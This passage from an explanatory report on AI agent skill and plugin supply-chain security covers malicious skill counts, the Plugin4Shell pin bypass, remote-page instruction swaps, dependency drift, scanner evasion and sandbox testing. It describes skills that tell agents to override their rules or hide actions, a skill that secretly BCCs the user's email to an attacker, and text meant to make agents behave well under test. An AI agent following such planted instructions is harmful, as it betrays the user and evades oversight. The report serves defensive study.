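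Both 0.16% and Koi's 11.9% are meant to measure the share of malicious skills, so the gap between them has to do with where and when the skills were collected, not with definitions. Liu, Chen and colleagues did not include ClawHub, and they collected their skills in January, whereas Koi examined ClawHub the day after one account had uploaded 354 malicious skills. Other counts on ClawHub also vary widely. The security company Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks, according to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks. *ClawdPwned* found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556, or 1.9%. A few accounts can add hundreds of skills in a day and the registry can delete them within days, so a percentage from one moment is a poor guide to the registry's normal state.

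Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 skills, sampled those that two scanners had both flagged as dangerous, and checked whether each made sense within its GitHub project. Of 2,887 flagged cases, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That percentage is a share of the flagged cases, not of all skills. It supports the view that most alarms concern harmless skills. An audit by Unit 42 also supports this view, finding that most skills do something they don't declare, usually because of sloppy documentation.

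However, the researchers had to leave ClawHub's skills out of the project check because those skills have no GitHub project to be compared with. An attacker can also give a skill a convincing background by copying an entire project, as happened with Paperclip.

### One actor and many install commands

One actor published 85 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills (54.1%), each imitating a different brand. The brands came from 15 industries, but the skills shared the same 26 lines of text, which assured users that their credentials were never transmitted. The skills also installed a program from the attacker's server. Without this actor, 72 malicious skills remain, or 0.07% of the total. Statistics on how a "typical" malicious skill works therefore largely describe one template.

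Liu, Chen and colleagues found 632 flaws in the 157 skills, with 84.2% in SKILL.md and 8.5% in scripts. By type, 33.1% were attacks through instructions to the model, such as telling it to override its rules or hide something. One email skill contained instructions for the agent to send the attacker a blind copy of every message without asking or telling the user.

The two percentages are compatible because most flaws in SKILL.md were not attempts to manipulate the model. The file held 532 flaws, but there were only 209 instruction-type flaws across all files, so at least 323 of the flaws in SKILL.md were of some other kind. The most common type overall was downloading and running outside code, with 159 cases. A set-up line for fetching and running a program may appear in the prose of SKILL.md, but it is an ordinary install command that points to a harmful download, much like the fake prerequisites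 in ClawHavoc.

Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude from the 84.2% that defenders need tools that analyse language, because code-checking tools would miss the main place where the attacks are. Defenders do have to check SKILL.md, but a simple search can find many install commands, and the researchers themselves say that fixed patterns could have caught the largest publisher's template. Analysing the meaning of the text is essential mainly for the smaller group of attacks that work on the model.

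### Why 157 is a lower bound

The procedure was strict and could miss malicious skills at each step. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, so they would have missed unfamiliar kinds of attack. Each test lasted at most 60 seconds, which is too short to catch a program that waits longer before acting. Malware can also detect a test environment and hide its malicious behaviour there. The study did not cover private repositories or skills that people share directly.

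To estimate what they had missed, the researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. They classed 1.9% as attacks that could be detected only over more than one session. If the same share holds for all the unconfirmed candidates, about 80 more skills were malicious, which would raise the rate from 0.16% to roughly 0.24%.

Another 93.2% of the reviewed candidates contained what the researchers call dormant triggers, meaning code that runs only under certain conditions and did not run during the test. Much harmless software has such code too, and the study's largest uncertainty is how many of these skills were malicious. If all of them were, the rate of malicious skills would be about 4%. That is very unlikely, because many of the skills that did behave suspiciously were legitimate tools, but the true rate could be well above 0.24%.

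The January figures are also becoming outdated. When the team repeated its collection later in 2026, it found more than 1.2 million skills, 12.6 times as many as before. Zenity (2026) announced in August that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries. That count can't be converted into a rate or compared with the winter counts without the number of skills Zenity examined.

Even an exact rate of malicious skills would not give a user's chance of installing one, because it counts a skill that nobody uses the same as one on the trending list. The Paperclip copies were a tiny fraction of the skills on skills.sh but were among those visitors were most likely to see. Estimating the danger to users would require knowing how many distinct people installed each skill and what their agents then ran, and the public install counters record neither.

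## Changes after review: updates, pins and remote content

A count of malicious skills, like a review of a single skill, describes the files as they were at one moment. An agent uses the skill later, often many times, and even after a careful review, what it runs may differ from what the reviewer approved. The author may have published an update, or one of the skill's scripts may download a newer version of a third-party package. A web page that the skill refers to may have changed. The installer may even fetch the wrong files and report that it fetched the approved ones.

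### Updates from the author

Most skills come from Git repositories. Git stores a project as a series of commits, each a snapshot of all its files, and identifies each commit by a 40-character hash. An installer could request an exact commit, but most take the latest one on the repository's main branch, and few record which commit they installed. Two people who install the same skill a week apart can therefore get different files. A version label such as "v1" doesn't prevent this, because the author can move the label to another commit.

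Automatic updates deliver later changes to people who have already installed an extension. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*. This is useful when an update fixes a flaw, but the user's approval of the old content carries over to the new. The attacker behind the Paperclip copies on skills.sh waited until the skills had gained installs before adding the harmful instructions.

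An attacker with a stolen account or an abandoned repository address can push updates just as the original author could. *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 report by the security firm AIR, puts the number of skills hijacked through their repositories at 925 and the number of agents affected at 134,000. Both figures are AIR's own, and the skill count is far higher than the 121 skills that Holzbauer and colleagues found open to takeover in March.

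### Dependencies chosen at run time

A skill's files can stay exactly the same while the code it runs changes. Python scripts can list the packages they need in a comment at the top of the file, known as inline script metadata:

```
# /// script
# dependencies = ["example-formatter"]
# ///
```

When an agent runs such a script with uv, a popular Python tool, uv reads the comment, creates a temporary environment, downloads the latest version of each listed package from PyPI and starts the script. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* demonstrates the risk with a code-formatting skill. Its script and the one package it needed were harmless, so a reviewer who had read the whole skill and the package would have found nothing wrong. But whoever controlled the package could publish a malicious version at any later time, and the next run would download it without a visible sign.

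SafeDep does not consider this a flaw in uv or in the metadata format. An author can specify an exact version, as in `example-formatter==1.4.2`, but the format recommends this and does not require it. Honest authors often leave the version out, so its absence is weak evidence of bad intent, even though a malicious author has good reason to leave it out. To close this gap, a registry or runtime would have to reject scripts without exact versions.

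Even an exact version may fix only the package named in the script, and packages usually depend on other packages that can change. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes how James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, measured these changes in an MCP server on an administrator's workstation in Corelight's lab. The settings specified one fixed release, and nobody changed them, but over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

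The server's developers had supplied a lockfile, which records the exact version and hash of every package the server depends on. The launcher, uvx, did not use the lockfile. It used the package's looser list of requirements instead, so it selected versions again each time it rebuilt the environment, about every two days.

Lagermann measured drift rather than an attack, but its frequency matters because a hijacked release of a package may be online for only minutes or hours, and each rebuild is another chance to download it. A hijacked release could do serious harm because MCP servers often hold the user's credentials. In one week, the MCP servers on that workstation connected over 1,600 times to the firewall and ten other management systems.

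Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. The recommended set-up for 23 of them would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or at each installation or image build. The sample is small and not random, so this proportion may not hold for MCP servers in general, but the problem is not limited to one badly packaged server.

### Instructions on an outside page

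On 22 June 2026, the firm AIR published an experiment with a fake skill that used a page outside the skill's folder. The skill offered to build a landing page for a brand with Stitch, a Google design tool, and contained no malicious code or set-up commands of its own. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) found that the file gave advice that would suit any new software kit. The agent was to consult the online documentation, treat it as authoritative, install the kit if it was missing, and spare the user the technical details.

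Only the address of the documentation was wrong. It included the word "stitch" but belonged to AIR, while the real tool is on a Google domain, and a reader would have had to know Google's address to notice. At first AIR's address led to the genuine documentation, so anyone who followed the link during a review would have seen what they expected.

After the maintainers of a popular repository accepted the skill and people installed it, AIR replaced the page. The new version contained an instruction to download and run a script, which sent the user's email address to AIR. According to The Hacker News, AIR based its figure of 26,000 agents on these messages. Nobody outside the company has confirmed its further claim that it could have taken full control of every agent. The evidence for the method is stronger, because the skill's file is public and matches AIR's description. Replacing the page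 was the only step that left no trace in the repository.

A hash of the skill's own files would not have detected the swap. If a reviewer had hashed the approved files, and the runtime had recomputed the hash before each use and stopped if it differed, the hashes would have matched every time in AIR's experiment. The agent's actions depended on both the skill's files and the text of the page, and only the page's text changed.

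An author can make the hash check cover the page by copying the documentation into the skill's folder, so that any change to the copy changes the hash. The copy won't reflect later changes to the documentation until the author publishes a new version, which is a problem for a new tool whose commands change often. The skill could instead keep the outside link and record the page's expected hash, but correcting a spelling mistake on the page would then stop the skill from working. A network sandbox helps only if it blocks the address, and a user who wants a Stitch skill to work has a reason to allow an address that appears to be Stitch's.

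Links of this kind are too common in legitimate skills to count as evidence of an attack. skills.sh displays a medium-severity warning for a skill that requires the agent to fetch outside pages while it works, but those pages are Python's own packaging documents. Anthropic's documentation also warns about skills that fetch outside content, because the content can change after someone has vetted the skill. Both warnings are accurate, but the user still has to decide whether to trust whoever controls the page, now and in the future.

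### Plugin4Shell: a pin that did not hold

The usual protection against unwanted updates is a pin. A marketplace reviews a plugin at one commit and lists that commit's hash, and the agent is supposed to install only that commit. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), GitHub's manual for the Copilot command-line tool describes a pinned install as unaffected by later changes in the repository's branches. On 17 September 2026, Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman of AIR showed that this protection could fail in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

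All four agents requested the approved commit, but none checked that it had received that commit. Git lets a branch have almost any name, including a commit's hash. If a plugin's default branch had the approved commit's hash as its name, Claude Code, Codex and Copilot installed the branch's contents and proceeded as if they had installed the approved commit. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit but then referred to it by a general name that a branch could also have. If a branch had that name, Gemini CLI made the same mistake.

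The missing check compares what arrived with what the marketplace had approved:

```
check out the approved commit
found = the commit now in the plugin's folder
if found is not the approved commit:
    stop and install nothing
```

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the repair as one line of code. Each agent needs its own repair because the agent interprets the pin on the user's machine, where the marketplace can't check the result.

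The attacker has to control the plugin's repository, but the victim doesn't have to do anything new, because background updates repeat the same unchecked step. When the marketplace approves a newer version and changes the pin, the attacker's substitute can reach everyone who already has the plugin. AIR built working exploits for all four agents. This shows that the flaw exists, but not that criminals have used it.

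Plugin4Shell is the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, as AIR calls it, only in a narrow sense. The ClawHavoc attackers had already reached users through a skill registry in January, though they did so by uploading harmful skills, not by exploiting a fault in the installer. AIR's figure of millions of vulnerable agents counts users of the agents, many of whom may have no plugin that an attacker could replace this way. The variant that affects Claude Code, Codex and Copilot works only with plugins from hosts other than GitHub, such as Bitbucket or a company's own Git server, because GitHub rejects branch names that look like full commit hashes. That rule does not stop the Gemini CLI variant.

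AIR told the vendors in June. The table combines its timeline with the vendors' pages as Digital Matters found them on 27 September 2026.

| Agent | Vendor's response | Status in late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed its fix on 17 June | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI added the check; AIR verified it on 12 August | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub replied that its platform blocks hash-like names | No fix reported |
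| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch a product it was retiring | No fix planned |

ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's reply, which is sound for plugins hosted on GitHub. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, and it still needs the check for those. Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which lacks the plugin pinning system that the attack exploits. Switching avoids the flaw, but users still need a way to keep a plugin at the version that somebody reviewed.

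Users could easily have missed the fixes. Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.179 list nine changes but not this fix, whereas OpenAI's changelog lists the added check. Digital Matters found no advisory from any of the four vendors and no CVE number. Companies often rely on CVE numbers to find outdated software, so some may still have old versions without knowing that those versions are vulnerable.

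### Hashes and lockfiles

The fix for Plugin4Shell checks a plugin once, when the agent downloads it. A runtime could also hash the installed files before each use to detect changes made by another skill or a script, but the common formats provide nothing to compare the hashes against. The header of SKILL.md has no dedicated field for a content hash or a list of dependencies, and Agent Plugins 1.0 leaves installation to each agent. Claude Code and Codex now verify pinned commits, but only for plugins whose marketplace lists a pin. This check does not cover packages that a plugin's scripts download later.

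A lockfile can cover those packages as well. For a skill, it would record the commit, a hash of each file, and the version and hash of every package that the scripts install, including dependencies. Developers of package managers adopted this design over many years. If a tool for skills has a lockfile, it typically records names and versions without hashes, so it can't be used to check whether the content of a version has changed.

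Skills are also harder to lock than ordinary software. One skill may install packages through several package managers, each with its own lockfile or none. An installation command may appear only as a sentence in SKILL.md, where a program that builds a lockfile from declared dependencies would miss it. As the Corelight case showed, a lockfile has no effect if the launcher doesn't read it.

Corelight tested a strict version of the remedy on five MCP servers. The team pinned each server to a commit, installed it once from a lockfile with hashes, started it without the launcher, and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the servers started 457 times, and each server's list of installed packages always matched the list from the day of installation.

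The disadvantage of pinning is that frozen software misses fixes. When the team froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, including some that were important for security. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected ones the next morning. Few people who install a free skill will do the same, and the skill's author may have lost interest in it. Pinning therefore works best when someone is responsible for updating the pinned version.

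### New consent when permissions change

A runtime could compare the old and new versions and ask the user to approve an update only if it adds a hook or an MCP server, pre-approves more tools, or needs another password or key. Corrections to the text would go through without asking, which would limit approval fatigue. Many current tools apply all updates without this comparison.

Snowflake, a data company, has built part of this into its coding agent. According to the *Cortex Code changelog*, the agent now enforces plugin policy when it updates a plugin, as well as when it installs or enables one. A plugin that breaks the policy after a change should therefore no longer get through just because an earlier version complied. The check enforces existing rules and does not prompt the user about permissions those rules don't mention.

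Asking users for consent again works only when a change shows up in the declared permissions. Skills don't have to declare what they need, so a harmful update may not change any declarations. AIR's experiment wouldn't have triggered a new request either, because the skill already included permission to install software and its files never changed. A malicious release of a dependency would also run with the permissions the skill already had.

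### Waiting before an update

A waiting period stops users' machines from accepting a new version until some time after its release, so that researchers and automated checks can examine it first. Some package managers have begun to offer delays of one to three days, but these are not yet common for skills.

The benefit of waiting depends on how quickly somebody detects a bad release. In the Paperclip campaign, a one-day wait would have protected users from the attacker's two PyPI packages, which researchers spotted within hours. Even a three-day wait would only have postponed the harm from the altered skills, which stayed up for weeks.

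A delay also holds back urgent security fixes. Users need a way to make exceptions for these, and an attacker may try to disguise a malicious update as an urgent fix. A delay again does not cover outside web pages, which can change without any new version for a runtime to delay.

### Recalling installed copies

A registry can remove a harmful skill's listing, but copies remain on users' machines, as they did after the Paperclip campaign. Copies can also remain in repositories. Hoppe found AIR's test skill still in the popular repository on 23 September, three months after AIR revealed the experiment. If AIR lets the web address lapse, the next owner will be able to give instructions to any agent that still has the skill.

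A proper recall would need the runtime to check a list of withdrawn skills regularly and refuse to load anything on it. Neither the skills standard nor Agent Plugins 1.0 defines a way to do this. Companies can partly make up for this by keeping an inventory. StepSecurity's *Agent Skills* documents a tool that lists the skills on all of an organisation's developer machines, where they came from, which agents can load them and whether they contain executable content. Staff can use the list to find and delete a known bad skill, but individual users have to learn about the problem some other way.

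If the list blocks a skill by name, an attacker can republish it under another name, and if it blocks by hash, the attacker can change one character. Blocking everything from the same account is harder to evade, but it also disables legitimate skills if the attacker stole the account. Whoever controls the list can switch off other people's tools, so the list needs strong protection and a quick way to correct mistakes. Users still have to replace any passwords and keys stolen before a recall.

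## Scanners: what checking a skill can and cannot establish

A recall only helps after people have installed a harmful skill. Registries try to catch such skills earlier with scanners, tools that inspect a skill and flag it if it appears malicious. ClawHub and skills.sh, the targets of the two large campaigns of 2026, both show scan results beside their skills, and a user can easily take a "pass" to mean the skill is safe.

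### Three kinds of check

The simplest scanners search a skill's files for fixed patterns, such as a command that downloads a program or the path of a folder where people keep their keys. More elaborate ones analyse the structure of the code and trace how data moves through it. Antivirus engines similarly compare files with known malware. These checks are fast and cost little to run, but a rule matches only what its author anticipated, and a match doesn't show whether the command suits the skill's purpose.

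Other scanners give the skill's text to a language model and ask for a verdict. The model can compare the description with the scripts and notice, for example, that a weather tool has no reason to read passwords. But it can judge only the files it receives, and many scanners shorten or omit files to save money. The attacker also writes the text the model judges, and can include a reassuring explanation.

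A scanner can also run the skill with an agent in a sandbox and record which files it opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed their 157 malicious skills partly this way. The result depends less on the skill's wording, but the test takes longer and covers only what happened during that run.

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine scanners. Each used rules, a language model or both, and each skipped some kinds of file or folder.

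### How registries adopted scanning

Underhill (2026) reported on 9 February, in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*, that ClawHub had begun scanning skills with VirusTotal after the ClawHavoc campaign. According to OpenClaw, the registry hashes each new skill and looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has no verdict yet, ClawHub uploads the whole skill, and a Google Gemini model reads SKILL.md and the files it refers to. ClawHub then approves the skill automatically, adds a warning or blocks the download, depending on the verdict. It also rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw told users from the start that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe, and that harmful instructions in ordinary language won't match a virus signature.

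skills.sh soon added checks by three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk. One of its audit pages, skills.sh's *virustotal-automation* (2026), shows a pass from Socket dated 16 February, with separate checks for malicious behaviour, security concerns, hidden code and suspicious patterns. The pass applies only to the commit named on the page, so it doesn't cover later changes.

By May, ClawHub was scanning skills with VirusTotal, a set of pattern rules, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. A language model then issued the final verdict based on their results and information about the publisher. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues compared the three scanners on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, but all three flagged only 0.69%. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a warning from just one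 scanner.

Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, explain the disagreement by the different things the scanners inspect. This is convincing for the skills that ClawHub rated suspicious, where most warnings came from SkillSpector and concerned permissions or unclear descriptions, but less so for the 206 skills rated malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of these. SkillSpector flagged only 14, but the other 192 had no SkillSpector result, so its low count reflects missing data.

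The comparison does show that a registry can't avoid false alarms just by requiring every scanner to agree. If ClawHub had blocked only the skills that all three scanners flagged, it would have stopped at most 14 of the 206.

### How the scanners did in tests

The security company Trail of Bits wrote four openly malicious skills to test the scanners. It reports in *The sorry state of skill distribution* that samples passed ClawHub's checks, Cisco's open-source scanner and all three services on skills.sh. The team needed less than an hour for three of the skills and a few hours for the fourth. Four samples can't establish how often a scanner fails, but they show that an attacker needs little time or expertise to get past a scanner.

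Real attackers have also got malicious skills past scanners. Between February and May 2026, after ClawHub had begun scanning skills, Unit 42 found five malicious ones that the registry hadn't blocked, including two that delivered password-stealing programs for Macs. In November, the firm AIR described TrojanPony, a campaign that spread Windows malware through copies of popular skills. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reports that one of these skills was still in a public directory during AIR's investigation, and that three automated services had passed it. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* explains that AIR's own test skill had passed the scanners in June because its harmful instructions were on an external page.

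Attackers also write skills with the review in mind. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) is based on 35,878 skills submitted to the service. It doesn't show how common hidden instructions are in any registry, because people choose which skills to submit.

Ji and colleagues, most of them at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested disguises on a larger scale. They took 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub and changed their appearance without changing what they did. One method got past each of eight scanners more than 90% of the time. Another got past most of the rule-based scanners more than 80% of the time, though its success rate against one scanner was 67.7%. In a separate test on 87 ordinary tasks, Codex and Claude Code did as well with disguised skills as with the originals, so a user would see no drop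 in quality.

The starting sample favoured the scanners, if anything. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* notes that each skill in the sample had already been flagged by at least one detector, so skills that every detector had missed were left out.

### Watching a skill run

Ji and colleagues then built a checker, SkillDetonate, that evaluates a skill by its effects. It runs the skill with an ordinary agent in an isolated Linux environment, where the skill's own files open normally. If the skill or the agent opens a sensitive file, such as a login key, the checker supplies a unique marker in place of the contents. Other files outside the skill's folder appear not to exist.

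The checker records, at the operating-system level, which process reads or writes each file, which programs start and where data goes. If a process reads a marked file and then writes another file, the checker treats the second file as sensitive too, even if the process compressed or encrypted the contents. The markers also let the checker follow data through the language model, whose internal workings it can't observe. The model never receives the real secret, so if a marker appears in a command the model issues, the data must have come from the protected file. When a skill writes new instruction files during the run, the checker has the agent follow those as well.

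The scanner checks the record against two rules. The skill must not send sensitive data to an address outside an approved list, and it must not write outside approved folders or run programs from untrusted sources. Tracking where the data goes mainly prevents false alarms. Without it, detection hardly changed, but false alarms rose from 2% to 16%, because many legitimate skills open a sensitive file or use the network without sending the file anywhere.

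SkillDetonate detected an average of 96.7% of synthetic attacks across the originals and both kinds of disguise. It caught 89.3% of attacks disguised by a method from another research team, and an average of 87.3% of real malicious skills. The table compares it with Cisco's scanner and with a language model simply asked whether a skill is malicious.

| Checker | Real malicious skills, undisguised | First disguise | Second disguise | False alarms on undisguised harmless skills |
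|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 98.6% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 2% |
| Language model alone | 84.1% | 79.4% | 56.6% | 0% |
| SkillDetonate | 87.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% | 2% |

Cisco's scanner did best on undisguised skills, so running a skill to check it has an advantage only when an attacker has made some effort to disguise it. Ji and colleagues had tuned the first disguise against Cisco's scanner, so the scanner's result on that disguise is close to a worst case. Any attacker could do the same, because the scanner's code is public.

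The 87% is also somewhat inflated, because Ji and colleagues began with 703 real malicious skills and kept only the 622 whose effects they could reproduce on one Linux machine. If the other 81 counted as misses, the rate would be about 77%. ClawHavoc targeted Macs and Windows machines, and TrojanPony targeted Windows, so a registry would need test environments for those systems too.

Most misses occurred because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out. The same skill could still succeed with another agent or on another day. In other cases, the attacker's server had disappeared or the skill needed an account that the test didn't provide. A skill can also contain text meant to persuade the agent to behave well during a test, and Ji and colleagues don't think any sandbox can rule this out.

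A test takes 153 seconds on average, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner. Testing the 67,453 skills in Koc and colleagues' collection once would take about 120 days on one machine. Repeating the tests every day, as ClawHub does with VirusTotal scans, would require about 120 machines running continuously.

### What an alarm means

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, of which 0.16% are malicious, the share that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. A scanner with SkillDetonate's results on synthetic attacks, 97% detection and 2% false alarms, would produce these numbers:

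| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 155 | 1,997 | 2,152 |
| No alarm | 5 | 97,843 | 97,848 |
| Total | 160 | 99,840 | 100,000 |

Only 155 of the 2,152 alarms, or 7.2%, would be correct. With the 87% detection rate for real skills, the share falls to 6.5%. Catching more of the malicious skills can't raise these figures much, since nearly all the alarms come from harmless ones.

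The false-alarm rate therefore matters most, and it is the least certain number in the calculation. It comes from three false alarms in 150 tests of 50 harmless skills, each in three versions. About 13% of alarms would be correct if the true rate were 1%, but only 3% would be if it were 5%. Real registries also contain password managers and security tools, which may set off more alarms than the skills in the test.

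The proportion of alarms that are correct also depends on how many skills are malicious. Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) reports that the security company ESET found over 3,000 malicious skills among nearly 900,000, or about 0.33%. At that rate, one alarm in seven or eight would be correct. In early February, Koi judged 11.9% of the skills on ClawHub malicious, and at that rate about 86% of alarms would have been correct.

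At the 0.16% rate, an install-time gate that blocked every flagged skill would be wrong about roughly 13 of every 14 skills it blocked. Users who noticed would soon override it out of approval fatigue. The same scanner would be more useful to a registry's staff, who could examine 2,152 skills closely instead of 100,000. At 500 new skills a day, ClawHub's pace in early February, they would have to clear about ten false alarms a day.

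A clean result is also evidence, though not proof, that a skill is safe. In the example, it lowers the chance that the skill is malicious from 1 in 625 to about 1 in 20,000, or to 1 in 4,700 if the scanner detects 87% of malicious skills. These figures assume that attackers haven't prepared for the scanner. A clean result from Cisco's scanner would mean very little for a disguised skill.

### Why strange behaviour proves little

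A scanner has no precise statement of what a skill is supposed to do. As with the backup rule, whether an upload is theft depends on what the user has authorised, and a scanner can't determine that from the skill's files. In Koc and colleagues' data, SkillSpector warned of possible data theft in 2.9% of the skills that ClawHub rated clean and 3.9% of those it rated suspicious, so the warning barely distinguishes the two groups.

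Legitimate skills can also look malicious. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's official skills for Office documents contain a script that loads extra code into LibreOffice, apparently to get around a restriction in Anthropic's hosted environment. Malware often uses the same technique. Cisco's language model rated the problem as minor based on the explanation in the script. That rating was correct, but a dishonest author might get the same rating by including a false explanation.

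Stricter rules can lead scanners to flag legitimate skills. In *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, Churchill (2026) ran SkillSpector's pattern rules, without its language model, on a small company's skills. The scanner recommended against installing 15 of the 53, almost all of them official plugins from the makers of tools the company uses.

ClawHub's verdicts show that people can also disagree about what "malicious" means. ClawHub labelled one skill malicious because it openly promoted ways around websites' defences against automated browsing. The skill could harm those websites, but not necessarily the person who installed it.

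Attackers can also test a skill against a public scanner as often as they like before publishing it. The fourth Trail of Bits sample took some trial and error, which the scanner's availability made easy. Trail of Bits contributed a stricter mode to Cisco's scanner that rejects files it can't inspect. This mode closes some gaps, but not the one the fourth sample used.

### Curated collections or more layers

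Trail of Bits concludes that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills, and advises against using ClawHub, skills.sh and similar registries for agents in sensitive settings. It recommends that organisations keep their own collections of approved skills, fix each skill to one version and control who may add or update it. Trail of Bits maintains a public collection of approved skills, so it has some stake in this advice, but its tests support its criticism of scanners.

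Koc and colleagues argue for combining several scanners with sandbox tests and showing users the evidence behind each verdict. Ji and colleagues would keep rule-based scanning as a lightweight first filter and base the decision on how the skill behaves when run. OpenClaw likewise describes scanning as one of several layers of defence. ClawHavoc is the best argument for lightweight filters, since hundreds of its skills followed a few templates that simple rules could recognise.

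A curated collection is the better choice for a company whose agents handle valuable data. Such a company may need only a few dozen skills, few enough for someone to read each one and investigate every alarm. Reviewers still have to read carefully, since human maintainers accepted AIR's test skill. Curators also have to turn away many useful skills or find time to review them, so open registries will continue to attract users. Scanning is worthwhile for those registries as long as nobody treats a pass as permission to give a skill access to passwords, private files and the open internet.

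## High-level languages: how long protection took

Reading a skill does not show exactly what an agent will do with it. Programmers accepted a similar uncertainty when they moved from machine instructions to high-level languages such as Fortran, ALGOL and C. A compiler translates source code in these languages into a binary, the file of instructions that the processor runs. A malicious compiler could add instructions that were not in the source code. Programs could also write to memory they were not meant to touch. That danger already existed in machine code. Some high-level languages removed it, but C, the most influential high-level language, did not.

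### A back door in the compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), how to hide a back door in a program so that it does not appear in any source code. He built up the attack from two harmless tricks.

One is a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. It can carry any amount of extra text and will copy that too.

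The other depends on the C compiler being written in C. Suppose its developers want `\v` to stand for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. They write 11 in the compiler's source code and compile it once. They can then replace the number with `\v`, because the new binary already translates `\v` as 11. Every later binary still contains the number, even though the source code no longer does.

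An attacker can make a back door persist in the same way:

1. Add code to the compiler that recognises the Unix login program and makes it accept a second password, known to the attacker.
2. Add code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into it, using the self-copying trick.
3. Compile this altered source once and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Delete both additions from the source code.

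Someone who reads the source code of the login program and the compiler will now find nothing wrong. Recompiling the compiler doesn't help, because the installed binary puts both additions back. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects against untrusted code, and that trusting the people who wrote the code may matter more.

Thompson had read of the idea in an Air Force report that he could not trace. The report was Karger and Schell's 1974 security evaluation of Multics, an early operating system. Accounts differ on whether anyone detected Thompson's own use of the attack. Wheeler (2010) writes in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson used it on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. According to the notes *Trusting Trust*, a colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself. If so,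 a bug in the back door exposed it, rather than a review of the source code. Criminals later used related methods, and jpluimers (2016) mentions in *Ken Thompson* a 2009 virus that spread through the compiler for the Delphi language.

### Compiling twice and comparing

Wheeler's paper, first presented in 2005, describes a way to detect such a back door. It requires the source code of the suspect compiler, A, and a second compiler, T, preferably from unrelated developers:

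1. Compile A's source code with T. The result, A1, contains different instructions from A because a different compiler produced it, but it should behave like A.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with A1. Call the result A2.
3. Compare A2 with A, bit by bit.

If A's developers built it by compiling its source code with itself, A2 and A should be identical, because two compilers that behave the same way have translated the same source code. A never runs during the test, so it can't interfere. A back door could survive only if T contained a matching one. T can be slow, old or made for another processor, which gives the tester many compilers to choose from.

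Henry Spencer had posted the idea in 1998. Wheeler gave the first public demonstration, testing a small C compiler called tcc with the widely used gcc as T. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source code, which may contain a back door that a reviewer would still have to find.

The test also requires that T give everything in A's source code the same meaning as A does, and that A always produce the same output from the same input. Even a timestamp that the compiler writes into the binary can spoil the comparison.

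Reproducible builds apply the same kind of comparison to ordinary programs. Developers remove dates and other accidental differences from the build process so that anyone can rebuild a program from its source code and check that the result matches the published file. In *reproduce.debian.net*, Levsen (2026) dates the idea back more than 30 years. Developers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, held their first meeting about it at their 2013 conference.

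By October 2025, the Reproducible Builds project could reproduce 36,285 of the 37,679 source packages planned for Debian 14 on ordinary PC processors, or 96.3%. Another 2.0% came out different when rebuilt, and most of the rest failed to build. Rudra (2026) reports in *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* that since 9 May 2026 Debian has blocked packages that fail the reproducibility check from its testing branch, where it prepares the next release. This change came 42 years after Thompson's lecture, and Debian's users will benefit from it without having to do anything.

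This protects them mainly against someone tampering with the computers that build the packages. It would not expose Thompson's attack if everyone rebuilt a program with the same infected compiler, because every copy would contain the same back door. Compiling twice can expose the attack, but Wheeler expected few people to do this themselves and suggested that trusted organisations publish the results.

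### Writing past the end of an array

An array is a row of numbered places in memory. Kendall (1983), in *Bcc*, gives an example of a common mistake, shown here in simplified form:

```
array a has three places: a[0], a[1], a[2]

for i = 0, 1, 2, 3:
    set a[i] to 0
    print i
```

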